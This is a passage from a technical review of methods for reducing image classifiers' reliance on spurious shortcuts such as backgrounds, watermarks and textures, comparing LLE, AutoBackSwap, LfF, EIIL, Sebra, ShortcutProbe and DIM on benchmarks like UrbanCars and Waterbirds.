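The pooled classifier improved on ERM in every gap, so pooling did not produce a Whac-a-Mole effect here. LLE did better than the pooled classifier on four of the five gaps, most clearly on Stylized ImageNet, but worse on ImageNet-R. Its advantage on cartons was four images.

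Most of LLE's protection against watermarks comes from the shift classifier. Without it, the ImageNet-W gap was −17.8 instead of −6.2, and the carton gap was worse than ERM's. Only one of the four heads was trained with random watermarks, and the other three outweigh it when all four are averaged equally. LLE therefore works on a new image only if the shift classifier correctly identifies the type of shift.

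Li and colleagues also used LLE with masked autoencoders (MAE), networks that first learn to fill in hidden patches of images and then train on ImageNet labels. They tried three sizes of vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | ImageNet-9 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
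| MAE, base | 83.7 | −4.6 | +24 | −65.2 | −47.1 | −4.5 |
| with LLE | 83.7 | −2.5 | +6 | −58.8 | −45.0 | −3.7 |
| MAE, large | 86.0 | −4.4 | +22 | −62.5 | −36.5 | −3.5 |
| with LLE | 85.8 | −1.7 | +12 | −56.3 | −34.6 | −2.8 |
| MAE, huge | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 | −62.3 | −33.2 | −3.2 |
| with LLE | 86.8 | −1.1 | +28 | −55.7 | −31.0 | −2.4 |

LLE narrowed every gap with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, a watermark still raised the largest network's accuracy on cartons by 28 points, even though the network's overall watermark gap was close to zero.

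### What each additional shortcut costs

An engineer can extend LLE by adding one edit and one head. Li and colleagues did this once, with an edit that removes colour and texture by reducing each image to its edges. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, the fifth head narrowed a ResNet-50's gap from −51.6 to −48.3, while the other gaps changed by at most 1.2 points. With two of the transformers, the carton gap widened by 4 points. A ResNet-50 head for 1,000 classes is small, with about 2 million weights compared with about 25 million in the whole network. Making and processing another edited copy of the training set takes more computation than adding the head, but this also grows only in proportion to the number of shortcuts.

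Someone still has to identify each shortcut and find an edit that works against it. Li and colleagues argue against deleting watermarked images as an alternative to designing an edit. Someone would first have to find those images, and a detector that works on English text may miss Chinese text. Many of the images also come from Chinese shopping sites, so removing them could make the classifier worse on products from that region.

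LLE is not designed for shortcuts that have no matching augmentation, and Li and colleagues warn that it may strengthen them. It made almost no difference on two test sets where the cause of the errors is unknown. A ResNet-50's accuracy went from 63.5% to 63.3% on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, and from 0.02% to 0.12% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. Li and colleagues recommend having a person help find and interpret the shortcuts before applying LLE.

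### Images with several changes at once

A photograph can have an unusual background, an unusual texture and a watermark at once, but each LLE head trains on only one of these changes, and the ImageNet tests never combine them.

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem with image corruptions. They trained networks on images that each had one of six corruptions, such as blur, inverted colours or rotation, and tested them on 160 combinations of two to six. Ordinary training worked far better than chance on pairs and fairly well on triples, but rarely beat chance on combinations of five or six. Training the network to produce the same features for every corrupted version of an image helped only slightly. How closely those features matched on single corruptions did not predict accuracy on combinations.

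A modular network did better in almost every case. It has one module per corruption, trained to undo that corruption's effect on the network's internal features, and applies the modules in sequence. LLE's heads run in parallel, so they cannot build on one another's corrections. But using the modular network requires knowing which corruptions are present, and its accuracy varied widely depending on where the modules were placed. The comparison with shortcuts is also imperfect, because these corruptions made the images harder to recognize but did not predict the class in training.

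The existing benchmarks may also be easy for the shift classifier. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MiMu* that UrbanCars fixes the position and size of its shortcuts, whereas their own experiments varied the font, size and position of watermarks. Their method for transformers requires neither named shortcuts nor targeted edits. It first trains a network with an extra penalty on confident mistakes. A second network then learns to match the first one's outputs and attention (the weights that determine which patches it uses), while random masking keeps it from focusing on one region. The method needs no shift classifier, but it assumes that reliance on shortcuts shows up as overconfidence or as attention fixed on one place.

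### When retraining only the last layer is enough

Freezing the backbone makes LLE practical on ImageNet, but a new last layer can only reweight features the backbone already computes. In Alavi's experiments, reweighting was enough with a pretrained backbone (95.7% worst-group accuracy on watermarked Waterbirds images) but not with one trained from scratch on biased data (19.0% on cats and dogs).

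An engineer can therefore test the backbone before choosing, by fitting a new last layer on images in which the edits randomize every known shortcut and measuring accuracy on similar held-out images. If accuracy is close to what the object alone should allow, the backbone has the necessary features. If it is low, either the task is hard or the features are missing, and the engineer can distinguish the two by retraining the whole network on the same edits.

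LLE scored 54.0% on UrbanCars with a frozen backbone. The way it trains and combines its heads is a more likely cause than features missing from the backbone, since Alavi's last-layer retraining reached 89.1% on a rebuilt copy of the dataset.

Texture on ImageNet is a clearer case for changing the backbone. LLE raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on Stylized ImageNet only from about 7% to 15%. A ResNet-50 trained from the start on style-transferred images reached about 56%, although its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. A last layer can learn to discount a watermark fairly easily, but texture probably affects most of an ordinary network's features.

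Freezing the backbone has one advantage when some shortcuts are not covered. Li and colleagues call last-layer retraining the more conservative strategy because it reduces reliance on the known cue less but also does less damage elsewhere. With only object labels on UrbanCars, for example, subsampling widened the background gap far more than DFR did.

Even a backbone trained for robustness can pass shortcuts on to new heads. *BiasFlow* (2026) measured this by fitting new last layers to frozen features. With a backbone from Group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 64.1% when training had also regularized the backbone. An engineer who later attaches another head should therefore measure reliance on shortcuts again.

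### Swapping backgrounds automatically

LLE's results on UrbanCars relied on exact outlines, which few datasets have. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduce this requirement to a few hundred roughly marked images. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

1. A person marks which squares of a coarse grid contain the object in a few hundred images. A small network learns from these to separate object from background in the rest of the training set.
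2. A second network fills the hole that each object leaves, which produces a complete background.
3. During training, the program picks a class at random, takes a background from that class and pastes an object onto it, after slightly resizing, moving or rotating the object.

The background's class is random and can match the object's, so with balanced sampling the background no longer predicts the label. This avoids the reversed shortcut that LLE's edits can create with only two classes.

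The method is most useful when the training data contain no conflicting images. Roder and Schweighofer removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the Waterbirds training set, then compared methods on the full test set.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, all training groups | Worst-group accuracy, no conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
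| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| edits from exact outlines | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | above 92.7 | 92.2 |

The methods that rebalance groups have nothing to rebalance in the second column because the combinations they need are missing. AutoBackSwap creates those combinations, and it needed 287 marked images to do so, about 5% of the training data. The method in the fourth row uses exact outlines but a different training procedure, which fills in backgrounds around the object and penalizes confident predictions when the object is missing.

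Roder and Schweighofer also built a dataset of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, such as city streets and off-road tracks. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, and AutoBackSwap had 87.2%. Replacing its rough masks with exact outlines raised this to 90.1%. The results were weaker on the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs. AutoBackSwap reached 64.3% there, compared with 51.3% for ERM and 79.9% for CLIP without any training on the task.

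Some errors in the masks matter much more than others. On Waterbirds, marking every square that contained even one pixel of the bird caused only a slight loss, whereas marking only squares that the bird filled completely caused a large one, presumably because the edit then cut off parts of the bird that the classifier needed. Filling the hole with the image's average colour instead of a realistic background caused a loss of only about 2 points.

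AutoBackSwap treats everything outside the object as one background, which could help when there are several shortcuts. On UrbanCars, if the mask contained only the car, one edit would replace both the scene and the second object, and nobody would have to name the second object as a shortcut. Roder and Schweighofer did not test this. The edit would still leave any cue on the object itself, so a watermark across a carton would move with the carton, as it did in Li and colleagues' background edit.

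Generative models can produce a wider range of edits. *ASPIRE* (2023) uses language-guided edits to find the objects and backgrounds that most often accompany a classifier's mistakes, then generates training images from them. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) generates new images from the regions that a classifier wrongly relies on. Both approaches reduce the work of designing an edit for each shortcut, but the generator can change the object as well as its surroundings, so the new image's label needs checking.

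## Inferring unnamed shortcuts from the model's own behaviour

Edits and group labels both require somebody to name the shortcuts first. If nobody has named them, an algorithm can use only the images, their class labels and the behaviour of networks trained on them. Many methods look for signs of shortcuts in that behaviour, such as which images a network learns first or gets wrong.

### One dataset, two explanations

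In *ZIN* (2022), Lin, Tan and colleagues prove that images and class labels alone cannot reveal which feature is the shortcut. Their example has a two-valued label and two features, the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the training images and colour in 85%, independently of each other.

| Features that agree with the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
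| shape and colour | 63.75% |
| shape only | 11.25% |
| colour only | 21.25% |
| neither | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce this table. In the first, shape determines the label except for 25% random errors. Colour depends on the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label except for 15% errors, and shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. A classifier should rely on shape in the first case and colour in the second, but the pooled data are identical in both.

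Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested several methods on new images in which the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Two of these methods, Learning from Failure (LfF) and environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), infer which images conflict with a shortcut. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead used a record of which half each training image came from.

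| Method | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Every method without the extra information failed on one of the datasets. Alavi gives a short proof that this must happen when there is one core feature and one shortcut. For a picture of a truck in an alley, the right answer is "country" if shape defines the class and "urban" if the background does. A classifier can give only one answer, so its accuracies on such images under the two explanations add up to 100% and cannot both exceed 50%.

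The result need not apply to a method that assumes something about how shortcuts behave. LfF and EIIL assume that a first network relies mainly on the shortcut. This assumption was wrong for EIIL when colour was the stable feature, because its first network relied on colour.

The other escape is extra information about each image, such as when or where somebody took it. Lin and colleagues' own method uses this information to divide the data into $K$ environments, then minimizes

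$$R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ extracts features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. $R$ is the average loss on all the data and $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$. The penalty is large if separate classifiers do much better than the shared one, which suggests that the features' relationship to the label is unstable. The method looks for the division into environments that makes this penalty largest.

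For this to work, the extra information must not help predict the label once the core feature is known. Each shortcut's relationship to the label must also differ between groups in some division of the data based on that information. The year of a photograph would qualify if trucks became more common in towns over time but their shape still identified them. Lin and colleagues prove that a division computed freely from the images and labels breaks the first condition, and they give EIIL as an example.

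The experiment used CelebA, with smiling as the label to predict and gender as the shortcut. Worst accuracy across the test settings was 47.6% for ERM and 50.5% for EIIL. The proposed method reached 67.3% when it could use seven other recorded attributes, such as eyeglasses, but only 47.6% with one. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%.

### Guessing from what a network learns first

LfF trains two networks side by side. The first uses the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the usual one. With $q = 0.7$, an image classified correctly with 90% probability keeps 93% of its usual influence, while an image at 10% keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on images it already finds easy, which are mostly aligned with the shortcut. The second network gives each image the weight

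$$\frac{\ell_b}{\ell_b + \ell_d},$$

where $\ell_b$ is the first network's loss and $\ell_d$ its own. If a truck in an alley has losses of 3 and 1, its weight is 0.75.

JTT trains a first network for only one or two passes through the training data, before it can memorize the conflicting images, then gives extra weight to that network's mistakes. EIIL also starts from a briefly trained network. It divides the images of each class into two sets so that the relationship between the network's outputs and the label differs as much as possible between the sets, then trains a new classifier to do well on both. DebiAN replaces the fixed first network with a "discoverer" that trains alongside the classifier and searches for a division of the images on which the classifier treats members of the same class unequally.

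Each of these methods describes an image's shortcuts with a single weight or by putting the image in one of two groups. That is enough for a single two-valued cue, but UrbanCars images fall into four groups, depending on which cues align with the label.

This problem is made worse because the network's mistakes depend on when training stops. Li and colleagues measured how often an ERM network's predictions matched the background, the second object and the car in the balanced validation images of UrbanCars. After one epoch, they matched the background in 82.6% of images, the second object in 60.6% and the car in 55.2%. After two epochs, they matched each shortcut in about 71% of images and the car in 63.4%. A network stopped after one epoch therefore makes most of its mistakes on images where the background is misleading, but after two epochs its mistakes depend much more on the second object.

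| Method | Training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| LfF | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, two epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| DebiAN | 98.0 | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 |

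With a reference network trained for one epoch, EIIL nearly closed the background gap but more than doubled the object gap. Training the reference network for two epochs reversed this pattern. JTT showed the same reversal on a smaller scale, and DebiAN hardly changed either gap.

EIIL's gaps are wider because the model loses support from the other cue, not because it relies more on the neglected one. A conflicting object lowers accuracy by about 33 points on average under both ERM and one-epoch EIIL. A conflicting background lowers it by 37 points under ERM and 33 under two-epoch EIIL.

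The snapshot also depends on the training schedule. In Alavi's rerun on UrbanCars, EIIL again used a one-epoch reference network, but its object gap was −10.1, the same as ERM's. An engineer who doesn't know the shortcuts has no obvious way to tell which cue a snapshot has captured. On ImageNet, each of the four methods widened at least one gap, and EIIL also lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.4% to 71.6%.

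### Partition-and-Debias: experts at several depths

A network can be divided by depth instead of training time. In *Partition-and-Debias*, Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) trained an 18-layer network on a version of Biased MNIST in which each of seven shortcuts agreed with the digit in 95% of images. They then froze the network and trained small classifiers to read each attribute from the output of each of its four blocks. Texture was easiest to read after the first block, position and size after the last, and most other attributes after the third. Even after the last block, every shortcut except texture colour was easier to read than the digit.

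Their method therefore tries to remove shortcuts at all four depths. It has two encoders with the same design, one meant to learn the object and the other the shortcuts. After each block, an *expert* receives the features from both encoders, $z_d$ and $z_b$, joined into one list. Each expert contains two classifiers:

- The bias classifier uses LfF's first loss, which favours easy images.
- The debiased classifier uses an ordinary loss, with more weight on images that the bias classifier finds hard.

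The printed formula for this weight is $\ell_d/(\ell_d+\ell_b)$, which would do the opposite, giving the truck in the alley 0.25 instead of 0.75. LfF's version matches the stated aim, so anyone implementing the method should check this term.

A further loss penalizes bias classifiers at neighbouring depths for making similar predictions, which should push them towards different shortcuts. A *gating network* then combines the four debiased predictions $\hat y^{(i)}$:

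$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p^{(i)}\,\hat y^{(i)}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{4} p^{(i)} = 1.$$

It computes the weights $p^{(i)}$ from the experts' predictions for that image, so they can differ from one image to the next.

After this initial stage, training continues with artificial combinations of features. The prediction for an image should stay the same when its $z_b$ is replaced with another image's, but change when its $z_d$ is replaced. A contrastive loss encourages both outcomes without requiring edited images.

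| Method | Seven shortcuts, 75% agreement | Seven shortcuts, 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.5 | 53.9 |
| LfF | 84.6 | 35.2 |
| DebiAN | 90.9 | 46.5 |
| OccamNet | 96.1 | 66.9 |
| Partition-and-Debias | 96.6 | 70.4 |

(Test accuracy in percent. OccamNet is a network designed to favour simple features.)

LfF did much worse than ERM here, although Shrestha and colleagues had found it almost 15 points better on their version of Biased MNIST. The two versions differ somewhat in their shortcuts and agreement rates, and the ERM network here started from ImageNet weights, so the ranking of these methods depends on the setup.

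Li, Vo and Nakayama also added the shortcuts one at a time, from digit colour alone up to all seven. Partition-and-Debias had the highest accuracy at every step. Its accuracy fell after the fourth shortcut, background texture, was added and then stayed almost level.

The ablations suggest that guessing the shortcuts accounts for little of this success. Experts at all four depths, without image weights or any other debiasing step, raised accuracy from 53.9% to 67.5%, most of the total improvement to 70.4%. With all experts placed after the last block, accuracy was only 52.1%. Training classifiers at several depths seems to make the network use a wider range of features, even when nothing identifies the misleading ones.

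The gating network doesn't improve on the best expert. On the 95% version, the four experts scored 48.5%, 68.8%, 70.7% and 68.2%, and their gated combination scored 70.4%. Gating beat a plain average by 2.6 points, so it is useful mainly for giving little weight to the poor first expert.

The gains were smaller on photographs. On faces with gender and glasses as shortcuts for age, the method scored 74.3%, the same as ERM. On the CelebA lipstick task, Li, Vo and Nakayama measured worst-group accuracy separately for attractiveness, makeup, cheekbones and gender, and the average of the four rose from 57.4% to 60.0%. They did not report accuracy on intersections of these attributes or on UrbanCars, so the method's effect on images with several misleading cues is unclear outside the digit data. The method also needs some conflicting images in training.

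### Clustering or removing what has been learned

More recent methods try to get more than a two-way division out of early training. Alavi compared several of them on UrbanCars.

| Method | Training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5 | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0 |
| EIIL | 98.0 | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 | 25.1 |
| SPARE | 98.0 | −7.3 | −6.1 | −45.4 | 32.3 |
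| Sebra | 91.9 | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5 |

SPARE was introduced by Yang and Dziugaite (2023) in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. They prove that, under their theory's conditions, a network's early outputs separate the images that contain a shortcut. SPARE clusters the images of each class by these outputs and then samples small clusters more often. In Alavi's version, it could form up to six clusters per class, so it isn't limited to one two-valued cue. But it relies on the shortcuts being visible in the outputs at one chosen point in training, when the network may have learned only some of them. SPARE reached the 32.3% in the table with its original optimizer settings. With the settings Alavi used for the other methods, it reached 22.9%, barely above ERM.

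In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) assume that a network learns an image sooner when more shortcuts agree with the image's class. They illustrate this with cows on grassland in the daytime and camels in a desert at night. The network first learns the background. Once the images it has learned are removed, it learns the lighting, and it learns the animals only after another removal.

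Each epoch has three steps:

1. Give more weight to images with a low loss, so that training stays on the cue it is currently learning.
2. Remove an image for good once the network gives its true class enough probability.
3. Record the epoch of removal as the image's rank.

A second network then trains with a contrastive loss that pulls an image's features towards those of later-ranked images of its class and pushes them away from those of same-ranked images of other classes. The ranking can record any number of shortcuts if the first network learns them at different times.

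With two classes, removing images can create a new shortcut. Suppose Sebra first removed every UrbanCars image whose background matches the car. In the 400 images left, every alley would appear with the label "truck", so the background would predict the class perfectly, but with the original association reversed. The network might learn this reversed cue before it learns to use the second object.

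Kappiyath and colleagues report that Sebra improves on earlier methods without shortcut labels by an average of 10% on UrbanCars. In Alavi's runs, Sebra tripled ERM's worst-group accuracy but had a wider object gap. Its worst-group accuracy also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points over three runs. Choosing the stopping point with group labels raised the average to 67.7%.

### ShortcutProbe and the hidden value of a balanced set

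*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts from the classifier's mistakes on held-out images. If the classifier labels both a sedan and a truck "urban car", Zheng, Ye and Zhang assume that whatever its features for the two images have in common is a shortcut.

The method describes these shared features with $K$ directions, the columns of a matrix $A$. It projects each image's feature vector $v$ onto them:

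$$s = A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v.$$

First it adjusts $A$ so that the existing last layer gives $s$ the same label as it gave the whole image, whether that label was right or wrong. A penalty keeps $s$ close to $v$. Then it retrains the last layer to minimize

$$\lambda\,\frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{shortcut}}},$$

where $L_{\text{true}}$ is the loss on the full features and $L_{\text{shortcut}}$ the loss when the layer sees only $s$. The ratio is small when the layer classifies images well but cannot do so from the shared directions. Several directions can cover alleys and hydrants at the same time, so the method does not depend on when the network learned each cue. However, two cars may be confused because their bodies look alike, and the method would then suppress part of the true signal.

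In Alavi's comparison, ShortcutProbe reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, higher than the 86.9% of DFR, which used group labels. But ShortcutProbe trained its last layer on half of the validation set, with class labels, and used the other half to choose its settings. The UrbanCars validation set is balanced so that neither the background nor the object predicts the class, and building it required knowing both shortcuts. Class labels on these images therefore supply the kind of outside information that Lin and colleagues' theorem requires.

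Results on Spawrious, the generated pictures of dogs, support this explanation. Alavi's validation images there came from the same biased mix as the training set. ShortcutProbe's worst-group accuracy was 55.1% on one version, the same as ERM's, and 32.7% on a harder one, where ERM reached 34.1%.

Zheng and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment supports the same conclusion. Each group is a combination of diagnosis, race (three categories) and gender (two categories). ERM's worst-group accuracy was 22.0%. Refitting the last layer on held-out images using only class labels raised it to 72.7%, and ShortcutProbe reached 75.0%. The search for shared directions therefore added 2.3 points to the roughly 50 gained by refitting. They found that $K = 6$ worked best and note that this equals the number of combinations of race and gender. This is weak evidence that the method found six separate shortcuts,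 because the six combinations come from only two attributes.

### Balancing the confusion matrix

Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, assume that a sufficiently biased network's predictions show which class the misleading cues point to, so they don't separate the shortcuts. If the network predicts "urban car" for an image of a truck, the method doesn't need to identify whether an alley, a hydrant or both led to that prediction.

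To make the network more biased, the method trains it on a random 10% of the data and keeps the half of each class that it classifies most confidently. Few of these images conflict with a shortcut. The method then trains a new network on this half and repeats the selection and training, three times in total by default. The last network's prediction $s$ becomes the pseudo-label for every training image. The pseudo-label and the true class $y$ together place each image in one cell of a confusion matrix. With two classes, the matrix has four cells, however many shortcuts exist.

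The next step is to reweight the cells so that the pseudo-label no longer predicts the class:

$$W_{s,y} = \frac{q_s}{P_{s\mid y}}, \qquad w_{s,y} = \frac{W_{s,y}}{M_{s,y}}.$$

Here $q_s$ is the share of all images with pseudo-label $s$, $P_{s\mid y}$ is its share within class $y$, and $M_{s,y}$ is the number of images in class $y$ with pseudo-label $s$. A second network trains on images sampled in proportion to $w_{s,y}$.

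The second formula seems to overcorrect. If $s$ exactly matched the UrbanCars background, each class would have 3,800 aligned images with $W = 0.53$ and 200 conflicting ones with $W = 10$. Weighting every image by $W$ would give both cells a total of 2,000, which is the intended balance. Also dividing by the cell size would reduce the totals to 0.53 and 10, so 95% of the sampled images would have a misleading background. However, Zhao and Zhang say they want stronger weights than ordinary group balancing provides, because the images in large groups are more varied.

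The UrbanCars results show no sign of a reversed shortcut. Accuracy was 93.0% on the training mix, with gaps of −4.2 points for background, −7.4 for object and −4.9 for both jointly. Accuracy on fully conflicting images was therefore 88.1%, similar to the best methods that use labels for both shortcuts. Validation needed only class labels, although a balanced validation set again helps to choose a good model. In the same comparison, DDB, which uses a diffusion model to generate extra biased images, had no gap larger than 1.9 points but reached only 86.4% on the training mix.

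Zhao and Zhang warn that the method may work less well when overfitting does not expose the shortcut. One case is CelebA hair colour, where only one group is rare.

### Distance from the class average

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the positions of images in a trained network's feature space. It treats an image as conflicting with the shortcut if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own. For each class, it then averages the features of the conflicting and aligned images, giving the two groups equal weight, which should cancel the shortcut. Finally, it rescales the features to bring every image close to its class's new average and refits the classifier.

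This works only if the shortcut is stronger than the core feature. In their model, the core feature has size 1 and the shortcut has size $B$ and agrees with the label with probability $\rho$. The distances identify conflicting images correctly when

$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2 > 1.$$

At 95% agreement, $B$ must exceed about 1.05.

The theory covers a single two-valued shortcut. Adding a second one of equal strength to the same calculation shows a possible problem. When only one shortcut conflicts with an image's class, the two shortcuts cancel out and the core feature keeps the image closer to its own class. On UrbanCars, the truck in an alley next to a cow would count as aligned. Only the ten images per class in which both shortcuts conflict would be closer to the other class, and the corrected average would depend heavily on those ten.

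## Discovering, describing and correcting biased subgroups

Pseudo-labels can guide training without identifying the shortcut. *Subgroup discovery*, also called slice discovery, looks for sets of images that share a feature a person can recognize and that the classifier gets wrong unusually often. An engineer can then look at the images, name the cue and choose a repair. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIM (Decomposition, Interpretation, and Mitigation) to find several such subgroups within each class.

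Two earlier methods also search CLIP's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which CLIP represents images and texts in a shared space. For each class, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, fit a linear classifier to separate the images the model under study gets right from those it gets wrong. The classifier gives a direction with easy images at one end and hard ones at the other. They also tried using the model's own features instead of CLIP's embeddings, but the model had fitted its training data perfectly, so the direction marked every training image as easy.

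*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) can find more than one subgroup. It fits a mixture model, a form of clustering in which each cluster has its own typical embeddings, true labels and predictions. Images in a cluster therefore tend to look alike and to be misclassified in the same way. Domino then retrieves text whose CLIP embedding matches the cluster.

### How DIM finds several directions

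DIM works on one class at a time. It embeds the images with CLIP and collects signals from the classifier: the loss, the output score (logit) and whether the prediction was correct, all recorded after every training epoch. It then uses *partial least squares*, which looks for a direction in the embeddings that varies together with a direction in the signals. If $x_i$ and $z_i$ are an image's embedding and signals at step $i$, both centred on their averages, DIM solves

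$$\max_{w_i,\,h_i}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(w_i^\top x_i)(h_i^\top z_i)\big], \qquad \lVert w_i\rVert = \lVert h_i\rVert = 1.$$

The image's score on the new direction is $u_i = w_i^\top x_i$, and $v_i = h_i^\top z_i$ is the matching score for the signals. DIM subtracts what these scores explain and repeats the search on the remainder:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - u_i\alpha_i, \qquad z_{i+1} = z_i - v_i\beta_i,$$

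where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ come from least-squares regression.

Suppose CLIP described each UrbanCars truck with two numbers: $a$, which is +1 for an alley and −1 for a forest road, and $b$, which is +1 for a fire hydrant and −1 for a cow. All four combinations are equally common. After the first epoch, the loss is 3 above average in alleys and 3 below on forest roads. After the second epoch, it is 2 above average next to hydrants and 2 below next to cows. Then $x_1 = (a, b)$ and $z_1 = (3a, 2b)$. The largest covariance is 3, between $a$ and the first loss, so DIM's first direction is the alley direction, $w_1 = (1, 0)$. Subtraction leaves $x_2 = (0, b)$ and $z_2 = (0, 2b)$, so the second direction is the hydrant direction, $w_2 = (0, 1)$.

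Each subtraction uses up one independent signal, so DIM would find only one direction from a single signal, such as whether the final prediction was correct. If both losses in the example had varied by 3, the two cues would have tied, and DIM could equally well have returned "alley with hydrant" and "alley with cow", which mix the cues.

### From directions to pseudo-labels and repairs

DIM gives each validation image the pseudo-label of the direction on which it scores highest, then measures accuracy within each subgroup. Zhang and colleagues count a subgroup as biased if its accuracy is below that of the class's median subgroup, so two of five subgroups are biased by definition, even if the differences are small.

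To describe a subgroup, DIM adds the subgroup's direction to the CLIP embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of aquatic mammals" and retrieves images with nearby embeddings from the web-scraped LAION collection. ChatGPT then summarizes the images' captions.

The engineer can repair the classifier by scoring a pool of outside images on the biased directions and adding the highest-scoring ones to the training set. Alternatively, the engineer can give the training images pseudo-labels and use a method that needs group labels, such as Group DRO or domain-independent training.

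A hard pseudo-label puts each image in one subgroup, which is awkward when shortcuts occur together. In the example, a truck in an alley next to a hydrant scores (1, 1), so it belongs to both subgroups but gets only one label. DIM can therefore use the scores themselves as soft labels $g = (g_1, \dots, g_G)$. In the soft version of domain-independent training, the training prediction is a weighted sum of the heads' outputs, $\sum_n g_n \hat p_n$. The soft version of Group DRO uses

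$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_n q_n g_n\Big)\,\ell\Big], \qquad q_n \leftarrow q_n\, e^{\eta\,\mathbb{E}[g_n \ell]}.$$

This formula has two problems for shortcuts like those in UrbanCars. Soft Group DRO requires labels that are non-negative and add up to 1. A softmax, the usual way to meet this requirement, would turn the scores (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into the same label, (0.5, 0.5), making the truck with two misleading cues indistinguishable from the truck with none.

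The second problem is that $\mathbb{E}[g_n\ell]$ averages over all images, whereas ordinary Group DRO averages within each group, so small subgroups contribute little even when their loss is high. With nearly hard labels, a subgroup with 0.25% of the images and an average loss of 5 contributes 0.0125, while one with 90.25% of the images and an average loss of 0.05 contributes 0.045. The weight of the large, easy subgroup would therefore grow faster. Dividing by the average of $g_n$ would fix this.

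### What DIM found

Zhang and colleagues used datasets whose classes have known subdivisions. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five finer ones. The aquatic mammals class, for example, contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. An 18-layer network trained only on the broad classes recognized 54.6% of aquatic mammals, but just 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. Breeds, taken from ImageNet, has 13 broad classes, each with ten finer ones.

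Two metrics were used to evaluate discovery. The first, a similarity score, matches each discovered direction to the CLIP text embedding of a true subgroup, such as "a photo of beaver", and sums the absolute cosine similarities. The second is the share of truly biased subgroups that the method identified.

| Method | Similarity, CIFAR-100 | Similarity, Breeds | Biased subgroups found, CIFAR-100 | Biased subgroups found, Breeds |
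|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 3.06 | 3.45 | 45.0% | 46.1% |
| Domino | 12.20 | 10.3 | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| DIM without the classifier's signals | 10.76 | 7.56 | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| DIM | 22.97 | 24.15 | 57.5% | 61.5% |
| DIM with true subgroups as signals | 22.03 | 25.26 | 57.5% | 61.5% |

DIM did best among the methods that don't use the true subgroups, but its results are modest. In CIFAR-100, where two of every five subgroups are biased, DIM found 57.5% of the biased subgroups, or 23 of 40. Random guessing would find 40% on average, or 16, and DIM without the classifier's signals found 21. On Breeds, where half of the subgroups are biased, guessing would find 50%.

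The similarity scores are in percentage points, so DIM's total of 22.97 means an average cosine of about 0.05 per subgroup, where 1 is a perfect match. A random direction in a 512-dimensional space, the size of some common CLIP embeddings, would average about 0.035. CLIP also tends to place texts and images in separate regions, which lowers these values. The score is therefore better for comparing methods than for judging whether a direction represents "beaver".

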